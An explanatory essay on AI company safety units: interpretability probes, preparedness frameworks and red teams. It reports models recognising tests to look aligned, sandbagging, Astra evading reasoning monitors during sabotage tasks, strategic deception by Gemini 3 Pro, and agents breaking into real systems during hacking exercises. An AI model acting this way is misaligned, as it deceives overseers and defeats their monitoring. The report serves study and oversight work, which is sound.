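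| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
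| Missed attacks that an AI had disguised as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Flash was slightly more accurate overall, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, which is that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defences. The company still needs other protections, such as closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

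These probes are also meant to detect harmful users, not a misaligned model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether probes would work on a model that was deliberately trying to evade them. The risk of evasion is greatest if developers use a probe's scores in training, because the model could then learn to get good scores without behaving any better.

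### An audit before release

Interpretability helped to correct a misleading test result before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to the DeepMind group's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this happened because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

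Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering, a method that adds or subtracts a vector in a model's activations while the model is running. Each vector corresponds to a concept, and adding or subtracting it makes that concept stronger or weaker. When the team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly removed the awareness, or lower, because changing a model's activations can have side effects. But the audit gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the 0%, and the test scores alone could not have done that. That is a real contribution to a release decision, even though Anthropic released the model.

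Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability group, cites this audit as support for the group's new approach. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he points out that simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

But Lindsey's own team, which produced the best example of interpretability informing a release, is less focused on tasks and relies heavily on curiosity. It usually starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking the final result, but not very helpful along the way.

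### New evidence about neurons

In 2026, several researchers challenged the belief that had led the field to sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study most neurons directly.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

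He also thinks that many neurons seem incoherent only because researchers haven't seen how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

The 90% is a rough estimate because, as Cammarata explains, it depends on what counts as one job and on whether to include weak activations. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, which have little in common. In both cases, the neuron made the model more likely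 to write "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Researchers can understand single neurons without understanding the model as a whole. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a model's prediction on any given token depends mostly on a few of its neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons, about 8% of those in the parts they studied, made the tested model's predictions 2.9% worse.

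In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then applied the same standard to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Each neuron may still be understandable, as Cammarata claims, but explaining a large model's answer could take an enormous amount of work.

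The neuron research is a good argument for continuing basic science. In DeepMind's experiments, autoencoders did badly at a useful task, but Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the method was flawed in principle or just needed improvement. If Cammarata is right, part of the answer is that the networks were never as tangled as researchers thought. He studied neurons for many months before reaching that view, and a strict two-week limit might have stopped him.

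The practical benefits are modest so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steer models about as well as trained methods and help auditors find hidden behaviours. They also used neurons to help test "unlearning" methods, most of which seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A company that relied on such a method might wrongly believe that its model was safe to release.

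One commenter on DeepMind's post objected more generally that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its uses. The DeepMind group agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy that work most. The group's members disagree about the right balance.

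### Does a team's place in the company affect what it studies?

Anthropic has an Interpretability team separate from its Alignment team. According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the Interpretability team's mission is to understand how language models work internally, "as a foundation for AI safety and positive outcomes". DeepMind's interpretability group is part of its alignment team.

It is not publicly clear which part of OpenAI its interpretability researchers now work in. Its safety teams now report to the company's vice president of research and safety, so the distinction between safety and research teams may matter less than it did before.

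OpenAI has also sought outside help. In the summer of 2026, as its staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, the same outlet added in a newsletter. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

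There is only weak evidence that interpretability groups inside alignment teams choose practical projects while separate interpretability teams choose basic science. DeepMind's group was already part of the alignment team in 2024, when it was concentrating on sparse autoencoders, so its position can't by itself explain why it changed course. At Anthropic, interpretability researchers helped with a pre-release audit despite having a separate team, and the Alignment Science blog published the neuron research.

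The interpretability team's place in the organization may still have had some influence at DeepMind. Nanda's group attributes its change of direction mainly to disappointing results and rapid progress in AI. But it also thanks Rohin Shah, the head of the alignment team, for many long discussions and for having been right about many of these points much earlier. People who work under an alignment researcher probably have more of these discussions.

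This is only testimony from people who were trying to persuade others to make the same change. Nobody seems to have compared similar interpretability groups in different parts of a company, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to answer the question.

Connections within a company may matter more once the research is finished. Adding probes to Gemini meant changing many parts of the system that runs it, which an interpretability group could not have done alone. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework with getting people to start on such protections well before they were needed. Their account is also testimony, but Google did put the probes into Gemini.

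## What do preparedness and frontier-risk units do?

Preparedness and frontier-risk units test models for dangerous capabilities and work out what protection each model needs. OpenAI calls this work preparedness. Google's frontier-risk work produced its Frontier Safety Framework, which got people working on Gemini's probes early.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

Companies differ in the details, but the work usually has seven steps. Most of the examples below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

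1. Staff choose the severe harms to watch for. Google covers weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, because its early research suggested that severe harm was most likely to come from these. In 2025 it treated misalignment as a more exploratory area.
2. They write threat models, which describe how each harm could come about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Staff then look for the stages at which an attacker would most need an AI's help.
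3. They set a threshold, which is the least a model would have to be able to do to cause the harm. Google calls this a Critical Capability Level. For weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift" to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what those people could get without the model, for example by searching the web. Google also sets a lower alert threshold, which warns that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment.
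4. They build and run dangerous-capability evaluations. For weapons, Google uses multiple-choice questions, which show only whether the model has knowledge an attacker would need. Open-ended questions show whether its instructions are complete enough to follow. Experts also work through attack scenarios with the model and try to get more out of it than the web would give them.
5. They judge whether the model has reached the threshold. Google's experts weigh all the evidence together and leave a safety margin for flaws in the tests and threat models. If they can't rule out that the model has reached the level, Google adds protections accordingly.
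6. They specify safeguards. Security measures stop thieves from copying the weights, and deployment measures, such as classifiers, stop users from misusing the model.
7. They write up the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and senior staff or an internal council decide whether to accept it. Some of this work now starts before there is a finished model to release: OpenAI has published initial guidelines for safety cases that cover training.

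Much of this depends on judgement. Google admits that its estimates of the harm from weapons are highly uncertain because there is little history to go on. For automated AI research, it doesn't try to calculate the harm. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's member firms on the main cyber thresholds and how to test for them.

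### Why a test can understate what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Testers call the effort to bring out an ability "elicitation."

Refusals are the simplest problem. A model that declines to answer dangerous questions will get a low score, but someone may later find a jailbreak, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release OpenAI model on practical virology, it checked for refusals and found none. The model scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

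The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model solves a challenge in a fraction p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In its hacking tests, Google DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt worked. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and a 98% chance in 200, so a tester who stopped after ten would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve it.

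Poor tools have a similar effect. Google let Gemini 3 Pro run commands and scripts, search the web and revise its plans during these tests. OpenAI reported results for Astra running with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, rather than the default settings most customers get.

Written tests are also an imperfect proxy for physical work, because much laboratory skill is tacit. A model that writes a correct protocol might still be little use to a novice. To test this, Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks from a biological threat scenario, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Google used the preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, but the trial had tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such trials are slow, so a company that waits for one may get results for an older model than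 the one it is assessing.

Some tests have become so easy that models get nearly everything right, and a high score no longer shows how much more the models could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research.

The most worrying possibility is that a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so the finding is evidence of an ability, not of an inclination. But it weakens the case for trusting low scores from similar models. Giving a model more attempts and better tools won't help much if it is trying to fail. Google has also begun to examine the problem, and the biological and chemical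 weapons part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Mandates at three companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all link dangerous capabilities to protections, but they draw the lines in different places.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023; OpenAI gave no version number when it applied the framework to Astra | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, with later changes to its thresholds |
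| Main severe risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, chemical and biological weapons |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Separate thresholds for separate risks |
| Main public write-up | System card for each model | Safety report for a major model | Risk Report covering several models over several months |

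In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to run the whole procedure. The head would be directly responsible for the threat models, capability evaluations and safeguards, and for making them fit together. OpenAI also wanted the head to revise the framework as new risks appeared. The evaluations had to be precise and robust but also keep up with "rapid product cycles", which is hard when a good biology trial takes so long.

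The job involved managing a small team inside Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI that builds evaluations and safeguards. Most of the people needed to carry out the framework worked elsewhere, in research, engineering, product, enforcement and governance, so OpenAI asked for someone who could get them to agree. It also asked for deep expertise in machine learning, safety, evaluations or security. Experience with biosecurity or deceptive models was welcome but optional.

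OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness who would make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", but it did not list the power to stop a launch among the duties. The role was therefore to produce and interpret the evidence, and other people could still overrule the head's advice. OpenAI reorganised its preparedness work in 2026, amid a dispute over whether it had disbanded the team.

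When Google published the first version of its framework in May 2024, its AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of the work. By July 2026, "a huge number of teams across Google" took part, according to Shah and Farquhar.

The Gemini 3 Pro assessment illustrates this division of labour. The alignment team supplied tests of whether a model can understand its own situation and act without raising suspicion, and helped develop the methods for checking that people could still read the model's reasoning. Partner teams supplied the methods for testing manipulation and hacking. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity team compared outside testers' results with the company's own, and an ethics committee of outside academics approved an experiment on human participants. The alignment team also helped design an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of AI capability, and uses it to choose which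 models most need a full assessment.

The framework grew along with the number of people applying it. Version 2, in February 2025, specified much more clearly which protections Google expected at each level of danger. It also added a section on misalignment, which Shah and Farquhar say Google was the first company to do. Version 3, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of version 3 to introduce Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe risks and carry lighter duties. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now covers misalignment and automated AI research in one section and misuse in another.

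A small research team could not have done all this work alone. But outsiders now have more trouble finding out who is responsible for a particular judgement, and a team called "Frontier Safety" would do only part of the work.

Anthropic made a more controversial change to its framework in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risk was low. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, criticised this change and also objected that Anthropic had created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across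 the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

A framework without a promise to stop can still be useful, because it requires staff to measure risks and publish their reasons. But readers can no longer assume that Anthropic will pause if a Claude model crosses a threshold.

### Gemini 3 Pro's hacking tests

For its cyber assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google first studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. Staff split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, and one or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost. Google then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

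Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $200,000 to write the code that exploits a flaw. If AI could do half of that work, the attack would cost about $100,000 less, ignoring the price of running the AI. Lower costs are likely to lead to more attacks, or to attacks by people who couldn't afford them before. A model reaches Google's critical level for hacking when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

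The staff could not measure that harm directly, so they tested four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. An outside partner helped them build 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. In a typical challenge, the model had to do one difficult part of an attack, such as exploiting a known flaw. Google and the partner expected these to become too easy for models soon, so they built 13 harder ones. Each simulated a whole attack, in which the model might have to explore a network, break into one machine, and use it to reach another.

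Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. Experts read the records of those attempts, decided the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had been.

In the second set, the model didn't complete any of the 13 attacks. Outside testers found it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Google's experts concluded the model had not reached the critical level. The company released it and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

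Google reached the same conclusion about the critical level for every other risk:

| Risk | Main evidence | Alert threshold reached? | Critical level reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Answers were accurate but rarely new or detailed enough to help a less skilled attacker much | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved; none of 13 full attacks completed | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Persuaded people better than flashcards did on most measures, but no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No |
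| Automated AI research | Total score on five research tasks substantially below the alert threshold | No | No |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness passed, and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None reported | No |

The cyber conclusion is reasonable but depends heavily on the 13 new challenges, because the model had solved nearly all the old ones. Google called the new results preliminary and did not report how far the model got in each attack. Those details matter because the threshold concerns how much the model helps a human attacker. A model that completes four steps of an attack and fails at the fifth scores zero, but it could still save a skilled person a lot of work.

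The result for weapons is also hard to compare with earlier ones, because Google redefined the alert threshold in between to track real-world harm more closely. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for weapons, and for a while Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. The new definition may well be better, but the different result doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro knows less.

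By October 2026, Google's assessments had become much broader. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google also assessed how well the misuse safeguards withstood attacks, and it wrote a general assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. It found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of that research.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Six months later, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

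OpenAI explained at the time that a model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways. It can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws while working on OpenAI's own test of 20 recently disclosed ones.

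Experts then had the Astra model attack a well-defended browser. Astra built a chain of attacks that started when the browser opened a web page and let Astra run commands on the computer itself, outside the browser's sandbox. It also found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, but the first definition requires many systems. OpenAI either had more evidence than it described or chose to be cautious. Caution makes sense because treating a slightly weaker model as Critical mostly causes delay and expense, while underrating a Critical one could let criminals into systems many people rely on.

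The finding affected both how OpenAI developed the model and how it released it. In August, the company moved risky work into isolated environments, limited network access and strengthened the weights' encryption. Monitors read Astra's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and testing, and could trigger a security response. OpenAI also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

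Some delays instead resulted from an earlier hacking evaluation, in which agents running on other OpenAI models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions for longer, and restarted its biggest one on 28 August. Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be risky, and Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during hacking exercises.

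OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By then, OpenAI had judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Whenever Astra uses tools for customers, a second set of monitors checks whether it is acting without permission and can stop it automatically.

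OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in this plan. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI argues that Astra is also better aligned, and so less likely to attempt sabotage. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But part of that evidence comes from monitors, and a model that is better at evading them will tend to receive fewer flags.

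A threshold written in advance in the Preparedness Framework led OpenAI to delay a flagship product and tighten its security. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final judgement itself.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI and Google in asking outsiders to criticise its reasoning in public. Its first step, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

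In February 2026, Anthropic published its first regular Risk Report, which argued, among other things, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

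The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and runs to 186 pages. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, and it is a good example of a safety case. The main claims are roughly these:

- The models probably can't do much harm in secret.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
- The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic has missed.
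- If they are misaligned after all, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Each claim serves as a backup for the others. If the alignment tests missed a problem, for instance, the models might still be too weak to do much harm, or a monitor might catch them. Anthropic supports the claim about hidden misalignment with its alignment tests, its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and a review of its training methods. It also had Claude review the assessment.

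Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from very low in February. It also disclosed some embarrassing facts. It had discovered a gap in its classifiers that lasted eleven months, which led it to change an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

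METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not investigate the models themselves, and called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

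The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is likely to fail as models improve. Google relied on this argument in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive people strategically in certain limited circumstances, but Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was still bad at stealth. If a later model is good at stealth, the company will need strong evidence that the model won't try to deceive people or that monitors would catch it. METR's reviewers found Anthropic's evidence on both points weak.

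Anthropic gave METR feedback before publication, and the reviewers made minor changes but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a detailed reply. It had announced that independent evaluators would get much more access in future, but the October reviewers had started too early to benefit.

METR did have that kind of access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could speed up other AI developers,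 which is plausible but also convenient for the company.

The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

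## What do internal red teams do?

Red teamers often don't know what they will find, whereas staff who test a model against a capability threshold know what they are measuring. AI companies now use "red teaming" for four different activities, and a team with "red team" in its name may do only one of them.

### From war games to chatbots

In 1812, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when its red teams simulated attacks on classified systems and reported the weaknesses. After the attacks of September 2001, the US military also trained officers to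 challenge their own side's assumptions. By then, red teaming could mean either breaking into a network or criticising a plan.

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. This definition covers almost any test in which people try to make the system fail. Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018, and OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

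### Four activities with one name

**Attacking the company's computer systems** is closest to the older meaning of red teaming in security. Google's AI Red Team simulates attackers ranging from foreign governments to malicious employees (Fabian and Rosenblatt 2026, *How Google Does It*). For example, the team may try to extract a model's training data or plant a backdoor in the model. Some attacks first require access to the company's internal systems, so the team works with Google's traditional red team to get it. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, thinks most AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act, for instance by reading business documents or unlocking someone's front door.

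**Provoking prohibited content** means getting a model to produce something the company's rules forbid, such as hate speech. At Google, the Content Adversarial Red Team, part of Trust and Safety, does this work. In 2024, Google advertised for staff to pose as different kinds of users and test its products for "unknown unknowns". The team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

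**Testing safeguards against misuse** means checking whether a company's protections hold up against a skilled person seeking dangerous help. It overlaps with provoking prohibited content, but the testers need much more expertise. OpenAI's internal red teamers test safeguards against cyberattacks and against biological and chemical weapons. The advertisement for OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* specifies at least eight years of technical experience with the risks of such weapons. The specialist also runs a bounty programme that rewards outside researchers for their findings.

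Some red teams **explore the limits of a model's capabilities**, which doesn't require any protection to fail. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the team tries to find out what models can do now and what they will be able to do next, then gives the evidence to policy and national security decision-makers. It also builds prototype defences. Much of this work resembles the dangerous-capability evaluations that frontier-risk units run.

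Microsoft's team covers the first two activities. It began with security but has increasingly looked for harmful content. OpenAI's cyber red teamers test safeguards and capabilities.

Anthropic has used the term in another way. *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* announced a team to red-team the company's own alignment techniques and demonstrate how they could fail. This is close to the military practice of challenging one's own side's plans.

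### Skills and outputs

| Team | Main skills | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Red Team | Security and adversarial testing, with specialists for subjects such as medicine | Findings for product teams; PyRIT, a free tool for automating attacks |
| Google AI Red Team | Hacking and machine learning | Accounts of each attack for the teams concerned |
| Google Content Adversarial Red Team | Unscripted testing in areas such as child safety | Newly discovered patterns of harm |
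| Anthropic Frontier Red Team | Security research, software engineering, experience with AI agents | Published studies, demonstrations for policymakers, defensive tools |
| OpenAI internal red teamers | Cybersecurity, model evaluation, or biology and chemistry | Risk assessments, automated tests, recommended fixes |
| OpenAI external testers | Knowledge of a profession, language or region | Documented failures, which OpenAI can turn into tests |

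Google pairs hackers with machine-learning specialists because few people can both break into systems and corrupt a model, its staff told Help Net Security in *Google's AI Red Team*. In its *Red Team Specialist* advertisement, OpenAI similarly asks for depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, and enough knowledge of the other to work with colleagues.

The teams also belong to different parts of their companies. OpenAI's cyber and biosafety specialists are in Intelligence and Investigations, which deals with abuse of OpenAI's products. But in spring 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* advertisement described internal red teaming as part of Preparedness, before the company reorganised that work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* advertisement places its team in the Policy organisation. In March 2026, Anthropic made the team part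 of the new Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

External testers supply knowledge that a company's own staff lack, and they have less of a stake in the launch. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company must decide which version to give them. A version without safeguards shows what the model itself can do, but it may be awkward to use and will be less safe than the product. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public has access to it too.

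### What can a red-team exercise prove?

A standard evaluation uses a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so a company can compare models or follow one model over time. Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random from some larger collection. When there are no failures in n independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below:

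3 ÷ n

The figure here is 0.3%, which is useful but applies only to requests like those in the collection, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

Internal red teams can look for failures in a model. One success proves that a failure is possible and gives engineers an example to work on. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use, because the testers chose prompts they thought would cause it. Finding no failures proves little, because other people might succeed with more time or better access.

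Open-ended searches and fixed measures work well together. When outside testers tried the speech feature of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, they found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A test that checked only the model's words would have missed this. OpenAI added protections and built an evaluation that detects departures from the approved voice. It could then use the evaluation to check whether the problem came back in later versions.

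### One exercise, from scope to fix

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on a Microsoft application that used AI to process videos. The red team played a hostile user and looked for conventional security flaws, especially ones caused by outdated components.

The testers examined the services the application relied on and found an old version of a common video-processing program. A flaw in it could have let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a specially prepared file. The application's developers updated the program and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which should also limit the damage from similar flaws in future.

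A team that tested only the AI model would have missed the problem, because the model had not malfunctioned. The case also shows how Microsoft divides the work between its red team, which identifies risks, and its product teams, which have the resources to fix them.

Exercises like this need limits. Google's red teamers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They can't bribe or threaten anyone, and they use synthetic accounts so that they never touch real customers' data. They also keep a detailed log, which defenders use to distinguish the exercise from a real attack and, afterwards, to see what they missed.

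### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One of its main lessons is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Mathematical methods can find inputs that break a model, but they take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model. Real attackers mostly write prompts by hand. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the request was part of a picture.

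Greater ability can make a model easier to attack. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which may also make them more likely to follow malicious instructions.

Some of the worst failures happen without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to get it. The team tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking about harming themselves. Such harms are harder to measure than security flaws, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the testers asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

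The team aims to make attacking a system cost more than the attacker would gain, through repeated rounds of breaking and fixing it. It doesn't expect to make any system completely secure.

These lessons come from people describing their own work and don't measure how much harm that work prevented. I trust them more on how to run an exercise than on how much exercises help.

### Claude and the Firefox browser

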